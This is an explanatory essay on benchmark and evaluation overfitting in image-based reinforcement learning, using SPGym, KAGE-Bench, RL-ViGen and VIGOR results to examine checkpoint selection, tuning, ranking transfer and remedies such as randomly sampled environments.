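Few real settings match the training conditions exactly, so the choice between a memorising policy and a more flexible one depends on how often unfamiliar cases arise. Suppose the memorising policy succeeds in 97 per cent of familiar cases and 37 per cent of unfamiliar ones, like OpenVLA-OFT with new starting poses, while the flexible policy succeeds in 90 and 80 per cent. If a share *q* of cases is unfamiliar, their overall success rates in per cent are 97 − 60*q* and 90 − 10*q*, which are equal at *q* = 0.14. The memorising policy is therefore better if fewer than about one case in seven is unfamiliar, provided that failures are equally serious in both kinds of case.

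## How do researchers come to fit the benchmark instead of the problem?

Researchers can overfit a benchmark just as agents can. Someone who tries forty learning rates on the sliding puzzle and publishes the best result has fitted the method to the puzzle, even though every agent started training from scratch. This is benchmark overfitting if the score rises without a matching gain on other tasks.

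### An unbeatable algorithm that cannot learn

*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) uses Mountain Car to illustrate the problem. In this standard task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Researchers have long known the best policy for it, so a "learning algorithm" that used this policy from the first episode would outperform every other algorithm, although it could not learn anything and would fail on almost any other task.

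Researchers can fit a benchmark just by tuning a method's settings, such as its learning rate and how much it explores. Whiteson and colleagues treat each combination of settings as a separate algorithm. Papers usually report the combination that did best on each task after some informal tuning. Readers don't see how much tuning was done, or how badly the same settings would do on a similar task.

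An experiment usually represents a wider range of conditions, which Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues call the target distribution in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They define evaluation overfitting as doing well in the experiment without doing well across that range. One form is the familiar data overfitting, in which a learned function fits one data set too closely. Another is environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself fits one task too closely.

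Whiteson and colleagues consider environment overfitting the greater danger in reinforcement learning because researchers usually have access to the simulator. Researchers can generate unlimited practice runs and try any number of settings, until they know almost everything about the test in advance. Whiteson and colleagues expected data overfitting to be a minor concern, since a simulator always supplies fresh data. Agents have since memorised ten photographs or a few hundred game levels, which shows that data overfitting can also be serious.

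A method can be specialised without overfitting. A method for robots in one factory should suit that factory, even if it would fail elsewhere. It overfits only if it does well on the benchmark but not in the factory.

Their remedy is to test on many environments drawn at random. They write a generalised environment as G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. For example, in a helicopter task from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, the agent must hover in a wind that differs from trial to trial. Researchers can practise on as many winds as they like, but they cannot know which one the test will use.

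SPGym varies the images but little else. Each run draws a new pool from ImageNet's validation photographs, so researchers can't tune a method to particular images. But the main experiments always use the same 3×3 grid, reward and limit of 10 million steps, and researchers can tune a method to those. De Oliveira and colleagues warn of "a risk of overfitting to our specific evaluation criteria" and publish their code and protocols as a safeguard. This lets others check the results, but it does not limit tuning, which a public simulator makes easy.

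### The best checkpoint for every number

KAGE-Bench's evaluation protocol makes scores look better than a user could achieve. Cherepanov and colleagues test the current policy after every 300 PPO updates, running 128 episodes under the training condition and 128 under the test condition. Each update uses 16,384 steps, so a 25-million-step run has about five checkpoints. For each measure, they take the run's highest value under each condition separately, then average these maxima over ten runs.

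An invented run shows the effect.

| Checkpoint | Success in training conditions | Success in test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The protocol gives scores of 0.95 in training and 0.50 in the test, a gap of 0.45. No single policy in the run has both scores. The gap is 0.85 for the final policy and 0.20 for the second checkpoint.

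Cherepanov and colleagues chose the maximum deliberately, because they wanted to know whether a method could close a gap at all, and test performance can peak at different times in different runs. That is a reasonable question for a diagnosis, but someone choosing a checkpoint before deploying an agent has no test conditions to evaluate it in.

Chance only slightly inflates the best checkpoint's score. If five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 0.50, the highest measured score will be about 5 percentage points too high, which is small compared with most of the gaps in KAGE-Bench. Real swings in performance during training matter more. A method that stays at 0.30 and one that swings between 0.10 and 0.50 do equally well on average, but the protocol scores them at 0.30 and 0.50. A fair comparison also needs the final scores, which readers can get from the learning curves the team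 published for all 34 pairs.

### Tests chosen with one agent in mind

Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs from a pilot study in which they varied KAGE-Env's visual settings and measured how much each change hurt a standard PPO agent. They kept pairs with severe and mild losses, including some easy ones to check that agents could play at all. The pairs therefore reflect the weaknesses of one small network trained in one way. A different method may fail on a change that PPO tolerated, and that change may not be among the 34. The researchers make the same point and describe the pairs as a reference set that others should extend.

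The team compared PPO with other methods on the eight "hardest" pairs, and the choice of pairs mattered. The eight include the pair with red platforms, although its loss of 62.8 per cent is only the eighteenth largest. The team seems to have wanted at least one pair from most groups. This was lucky, because training with randomly coloured blocks hurt on that pair and helped on the other seven. If the team had taken the eight largest losses, the coloured blocks might have looked like an improvement everywhere.

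Part of those seven gains under test conditions may come from more dependable learning rather than a better response to unfamiliar images. For all eight pairs, agents trained with the blocks succeeded in every episode under the training conditions, while plain PPO averaged between 0.60 and 0.95. Some plain PPO runs never learned the unaltered game properly.

### Tuning on the puzzle itself

The SPGym paper tunes two settings on its own task, including SAC's preference for random actions. It tunes that preference on pools of one picture, so SAC's results on larger pools come from a setting chosen for the smallest.

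The team also searched for the best way to alter training images, using pools of five pictures. Three of the add-on methods need such alterations, and the best recipe for each was to turn the image grey one time in five and then shuffle its colour channels. Drawing the pictures at random kept the recipe from fitting particular photographs, but it still fits the puzzle. Colour swaps leave every patch where it was, and the search scored recipes by the number of steps to 80 per cent success, the same measure that the final comparison uses.

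The recipe may not have produced the published results. The appendix contradicts the text, listing the settings as random crops for two of the methods, and crops, channel shuffling and colour jitter for the third.

De Oliveira and colleagues did no comparable search for the remaining add-ons. They say they wanted to measure each method's performance with minimal tuning, and that they may not have seen any method at its best.

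### What the 80 per cent mark leaves out

An agent can wander for hundreds of moves and still reach 80 per cent success, because an episode allows 1,000 moves. The team also stopped a run once the agent had solved 100 puzzles in a row. To see what early stopping hid, they trained new agents on one picture for the full 10 million steps. The table shows the average number of moves per solution. Its middle column gives the solution lengths from the appendix for the main experiments, where training stopped early.

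| Algorithm | First 100 solved puzzles | End of runs that stopped early | End of 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 214 | 73 | 31 |
| SAC | 64 | 87 | 57 |
| DreamerV3 | 126 | 84 | 23 |

DreamerV3 ended close to the perfect player's average of 22 moves, and PPO's solutions shrank to a seventh of their initial length. SAC had the shortest solutions of the three at first and the longest at the end, although it is the quickest to reach 80 per cent success on one picture. Its fixed bonus for random actions may have kept it from settling on the shortest route, but the team did not test this.

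The first two columns should describe similar agents, and the paper does not explain why they differ so much. The comparison also covers only one picture. With ten pictures and early stopping, the appendix gives 79 moves for SAC and 33 for DreamerV3, which suggests that the quality gap extends beyond the easiest pool.

Steps to 80 per cent is still a reasonable measure of how fast an agent learns to read the tiles. But a researcher who optimised only that number would have no reason to care whether solutions take 30 moves or 200.

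### Seven additions to SAC

The clearest product of SPGym's protocol is its comparison of seven methods that help an agent learn from images, each added to SAC. Four have come up already: RAD alters stored images, CURL matches altered copies of an image, DBC matches images that lead to similar rewards and next states, and SAC-AE learns to reconstruct the image. The other three are these:

- SPR (self-predictive representations) trains the encoder so that the agent can predict its own future codes several steps ahead.
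- SAC-VAE also reconstructs the image, but from a code with random variation added and a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve.
- SB, a "simple baseline" that Tomar and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts only the next code and the reward.

The figures below, from the appendix, are millions of steps to 80 per cent success. As before, 10.00 means that no run reached that level in time.

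| Method | 1 picture | 5 pictures | 10 pictures | Final success, 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.65 | 100% |
| RAD | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 100% |
| CURL | 0.46 | 1.56 | 5.24 | 100% |
| SPR | 2.09 | 3.68 | 10.00 | 9% |
| DBC | 0.44 | 0.99 | 10.00 | 2% |
| SAC-AE | 0.42 | 1.04 | 2.03 | 100% |
| SAC-VAE | 1.13 | 5.30 | 10.00 | 25% |
| SB | 0.98 | 2.08 | 10.00 | 3% |

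Only RAD improved on plain SAC, and it did so by a wide margin, with half the steps on ten pictures. RAD runs took about two hours, the same as plain SAC, while SPR and SB runs took up to eleven. Differences in tuning cannot fully explain the ranking, since CURL and SPR had the same search for image alterations as RAD and still did worse than plain SAC.

The four methods that failed on ten pictures also had the lowest probe accuracy, between 65 and 82 per cent, compared with 89 to 93 per cent for the others. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested a cause for each failure but did not test these explanations. SPR and SB, for example, rely on codes changing smoothly from step to step, but in the puzzle a single slide changes a large part of the image.

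The table in the main text gives different figures for plain SAC, DBC and SAC-AE. For example, it lists 2.13 million steps for DBC on ten pictures. Some of its numbers seem to be misplaced, since its figures for DBC and SAC-AE on one picture match the appendix's figures for five. The appendix is more reliable, as it fits the paper's statement that DBC needs more steps than plain SAC.

RAD beat DreamerV3 at every pool size on which the team ran both, although the text also says that DreamerV3 consistently beat all the PPO and SAC variants. With ten pictures, RAD needed 0.82 million steps and DreamerV3 needed 1.44 million. Plain SAC was also faster than DreamerV3 with one and five pictures. DreamerV3's advantage appears with 30 or more pictures, where plain SAC breaks down. The team never ran RAD on more than ten, so these experiments don't show whether RAD or DreamerV3 copes better with 50.

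Each figure is an average of five runs. The published error margins are 1.96 standard errors, which is usual for large samples, but with five runs they should be about 2.8 standard errors, or some 40 per cent wider. With the wider margins, RAD's lead over SAC remains statistically significant, but the difference between SAC and SAC-AE on ten pictures does not. Given how much the runs varied, it would take about 17 runs of each to detect a difference of that size reliably.

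### Do rankings carry over to other tasks?

If a ranking of methods reflected a general ability to learn from images, it would be much the same on another benchmark. De Oliveira and colleagues report that Tomar and colleagues had already seen many of these methods underperform or fail outside the domain they were built for. Tomar and colleagues' own simple baseline also did poorly on SPGym, where it solved 3 per cent of puzzles with ten pictures.

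Random cropping and shifting are standard in robot control from images. But when Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO on KAGE-Bench with randomly cropped and resized images, the agents succeeded in about 1 per cent of episodes, even under the training conditions. With the coloured blocks, the same algorithm got perfect training scores. Cropping probably failed because a jump depends on exactly where the character and the next ledge are on the screen, and cropping moves both or even cuts the character out of the picture.

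The team also tried CURL, DrQ, which averages its value estimates over slightly shifted copies of an image, and SVEA, which trains on altered images but takes its learning targets from unaltered ones. All three failed in the same way, and the team again blames spatial alterations, but this is less certain. The three methods belong to another family of algorithms, which learn from stored experience, and ran on different software through an adapter. The team did not run any of them without the alterations, so the algorithms or their settings may be at fault. CURL, at least, did not fail on SPGym, where it solved every training puzzle with ten pictures.

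Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, looked for a method that would win everywhere and didn't find one. They put eight methods into the same software, trained each in one fixed scene per task, and tested them in altered scenes:

- PIE-G, which starts from a network trained on ImageNet, did best at indoor navigation and at tasks for a robot hand.
- SRM, which removes random frequencies from training images, did best at driving, where rain and darkness change an image's frequencies a great deal.
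- SGQN, which learns to keep the parts of an image that matter for decisions and drop the background, held up best when the camera moved a long way.
- No method did well when the road layout changed, or when the team swapped one robot arm for another.

SGQN did poorly in first-person views of rooms and roads, losing the advantage it had on the DeepMind Control Suite. Its approach suits that benchmark, where a single robot stands in the middle of an irrelevant background, but the first-person views have no such robot to pick out. Yuan and colleagues argue that testing methods on a few such benchmarks encourages overfitting to them and has distorted the picture of progress. Their evidence comes from five runs per task, and some of their tests change the road or the robot's body as well as the images.

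More recent results give a rough measure of how well rankings transfer. Park and colleagues compared VIGOR with eight other methods on the control suite and on Robosuite, a set of tasks for simulated robot arms. They trained every agent in unaltered scenes and tested it in altered ones. The first four methods in the table directly learn how to act, and the other four first learn a model of the task. The scores are returns averaged over all the tests, from ten runs each.

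| Method | Control suite | Rank | Robosuite | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 752 | 1 | 91.8 | 1 |
| SVEA | 726 | 2 | 82.8 | 2 |
| SimGRL | 710 | 3 | 40.3 | 7 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 6 | 41.0 | 6 |
| HRSSM | 663 | 4 | 45.1 | 5 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 5 | 64.3 | 3 |
| Dr. G | 624 | 7 | 54.0 | 4 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 8 | 40.2 | 8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.64. The two best methods and the worst keep their places, but SimGRL falls from third to seventh. With only eight methods, a correlation of this size could be due to chance. The order also depends on the averaging method. Leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results moves Dr. G from fourth to seventh on Robosuite.

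Settings transferred between benchmarks less well than methods did. Park and colleagues tried several ways of mixing mildly and strongly altered images during training. Using only mild alterations gave 83 per cent of VIGOR's return on the control suite and 47 per cent on Robosuite's robot arm tasks, while using only strong ones gave 48 and 62 per cent. Of these two options, a team that tuned on the control suite alone would have chosen the one that did worse on Robosuite. VIGOR's even split between mild and strong alterations was best on both benchmarks. However, these scores come from the test conditions, so they can't show how well anyone could have chosen the split without seeing those conditions.

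### Training on a copy of the test

The most direct way to fit a benchmark of visual changes is to train on those changes. VIGOR's strong alteration, called random overlay, blends other pictures into the training frames. One of the standard test conditions puts a video behind the robot. Hansen and Wang introduced the overlay in the same paper as the benchmark with video backgrounds. An agent trained with overlays has never seen the test videos, but it has seen similar changes.

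Park and colleagues replaced the overlay with two very different alterations, one that distorts textures and one that masks frequencies, and report that VIGOR still performed well under the test conditions. This counts against the idea that VIGOR does well only because it trained on images resembling the test. But they compared the alterations on three control-suite tasks, not on Robosuite, where the changes are more severe. All three alterations also change only appearance. When the team rotated the camera, which moves everything in the image, VIGOR still struggled.

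The results for coloured blocks in KAGE-Bench show a similar pattern. Average return improved by more than 1,000 on the two background pairs, where a patch of unfamiliar colour is close to what the agent saw in training. Success rose only from 0.01 to 0.03 when every hue in the image was shifted, a change that resembles a coloured block much less.

The overlap is clearest in SPGym, where turning images grey and shuffling their colour channels are part of both the training recipe and the list of test changes. RAD trained with this recipe but still did worse than plain SAC on altered images with pools of five and ten images. Training on some of the test changes does not guarantee a better score, but it makes a good score harder to interpret. Reporting separate results for changes that were and were not used in training would solve that.

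### Evidence that reusing a test does little harm

In image classification, researchers seem to have made real progress despite reusing the same test sets for years. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues closely followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But classifiers that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, often by a larger margin. If the gains had come from fitting the old tests, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

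Roelofs and colleagues similarly found little sign of substantial overfitting that year in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their score on one test set throughout and the organisers rank them on another at the end. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new pictures had been selected, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points unexplained.

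These studies used new examples of the same kind, so they are evidence about data overfitting. SPGym's users are unlikely to fit particular photographs because it already draws new ones for every run. The studies don't test for environment overfitting, because classifiers did the same task on the new ImageNet pictures. Comparing results on two benchmarks is a better test of that. Among VIGOR's rivals, the best methods kept their places across two benchmarks while the middle of the ranking changed.

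Reinforcement learning is also more vulnerable to benchmark fitting than image classification was. KAGE-Bench has 34 published test conditions, while ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images. Anyone can read in a text file that one of the KAGE-Bench conditions turns the platforms red. A designer who knows about a change can train the agent to handle it, and this is often the whole purpose of a method.

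### Remedies

The random sampling that Whiteson and colleagues propose has an open and a secret version. In the open version, everyone knows the set of environments and the sampling probabilities, and only the particular draws are new. Researchers can use it for years and compare results over time, but the known set may only approximate the real conditions, and methods can then fit the approximation. In the secret version, researchers see a few sample environments, and a trusted third party tests their agents on others. This protects better against such fitting, but it is more suitable for competitions than for long-term research because organisers can't keep the environments secret for years.

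A third version keeps everything public but adds a second random draw. The evaluator first draws a generalised environment, then draws a series of test environments from it. For KAGE-Bench, one draw of the generalised environment might choose changes to lighting and camera filters, and another might choose changes to backgrounds and moving figures. Researchers could not prepare an agent for just one family of changes, because they would not know which family would be drawn. They would still have to specify which families are possible, so they could still fit an agent to that set.

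Researchers can already create new pairs from KAGE-Env's 93 settings. A run takes about 1.5 hours including the evaluations, so testing a method on eight new pairs with ten runs each would take about 120 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 500 for the full benchmark. Someone would need to check each new pair first, since a random setting can completely hide the next ledge.

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, apply the open version to heating and cooling. Their generator produced 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, which they split into a training set and a test set. They also divide an agent's return by that of a conventional controller in the same building. This addresses Whiteson and colleagues' concern that scores from different environments may not be on the same scale, so one environment with large numbers can dominate the average.

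A separate validation axis would fix most of the problems with choosing the best checkpoint. In KAGE-Bench, a researcher could pick the checkpoint, the image alterations and the learning rate by success under changed backgrounds, and then report results only for filters, lighting, distractors and platforms. The coloured blocks would probably have passed this selection, since they helped on the backgrounds, but the published score would then have shown their weakness on the red platforms. A validation axis that has little in common with the test axes may select the wrong checkpoint, so it would be wise to rotate the axes and report the results of each rotation.

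Using one group of settings for all environments also limits tuning. Park and colleagues added VIGOR's training to DreamerV3 without tuning it for that algorithm, and average returns under test conditions rose from 635 to 768 on the control suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite. A gain is more convincing when it needs no new settings. But shared settings can still be unfair. SPGym's add-on methods all used the same learning rate and the same weight for their extra objectives, which may have suited some far better than others. It would be fairer to give every method the same number of tuning runs, on environments left out of the final test, and a paper can report that number in one line.

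More runs help, but the number needed is often large. In KAGE-Bench, many averages combine a few runs that got stuck with others that finished. It takes about 200 runs of each method, or 300 GPU-hours per method, to show reliably that one gets stuck 10 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. With ten runs, only large differences are reliable. Picking the method with the best average makes this worse. If eight methods were equally good, the best average would still be about 1.4 standard errors too high.

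Reporting several measures takes less compute than doing several hundred runs. SPGym could continue each run for a fixed time after the agent reaches 80 per cent success, then report the length of its solutions alongside the number of steps it took to reach that mark. KAGE-Bench already reports distance, return and success, and could give results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one. A researcher can still tune to three measures, but a trick that raises one often lowers another. For example, the policy that always presses right and jump has a very poor return.
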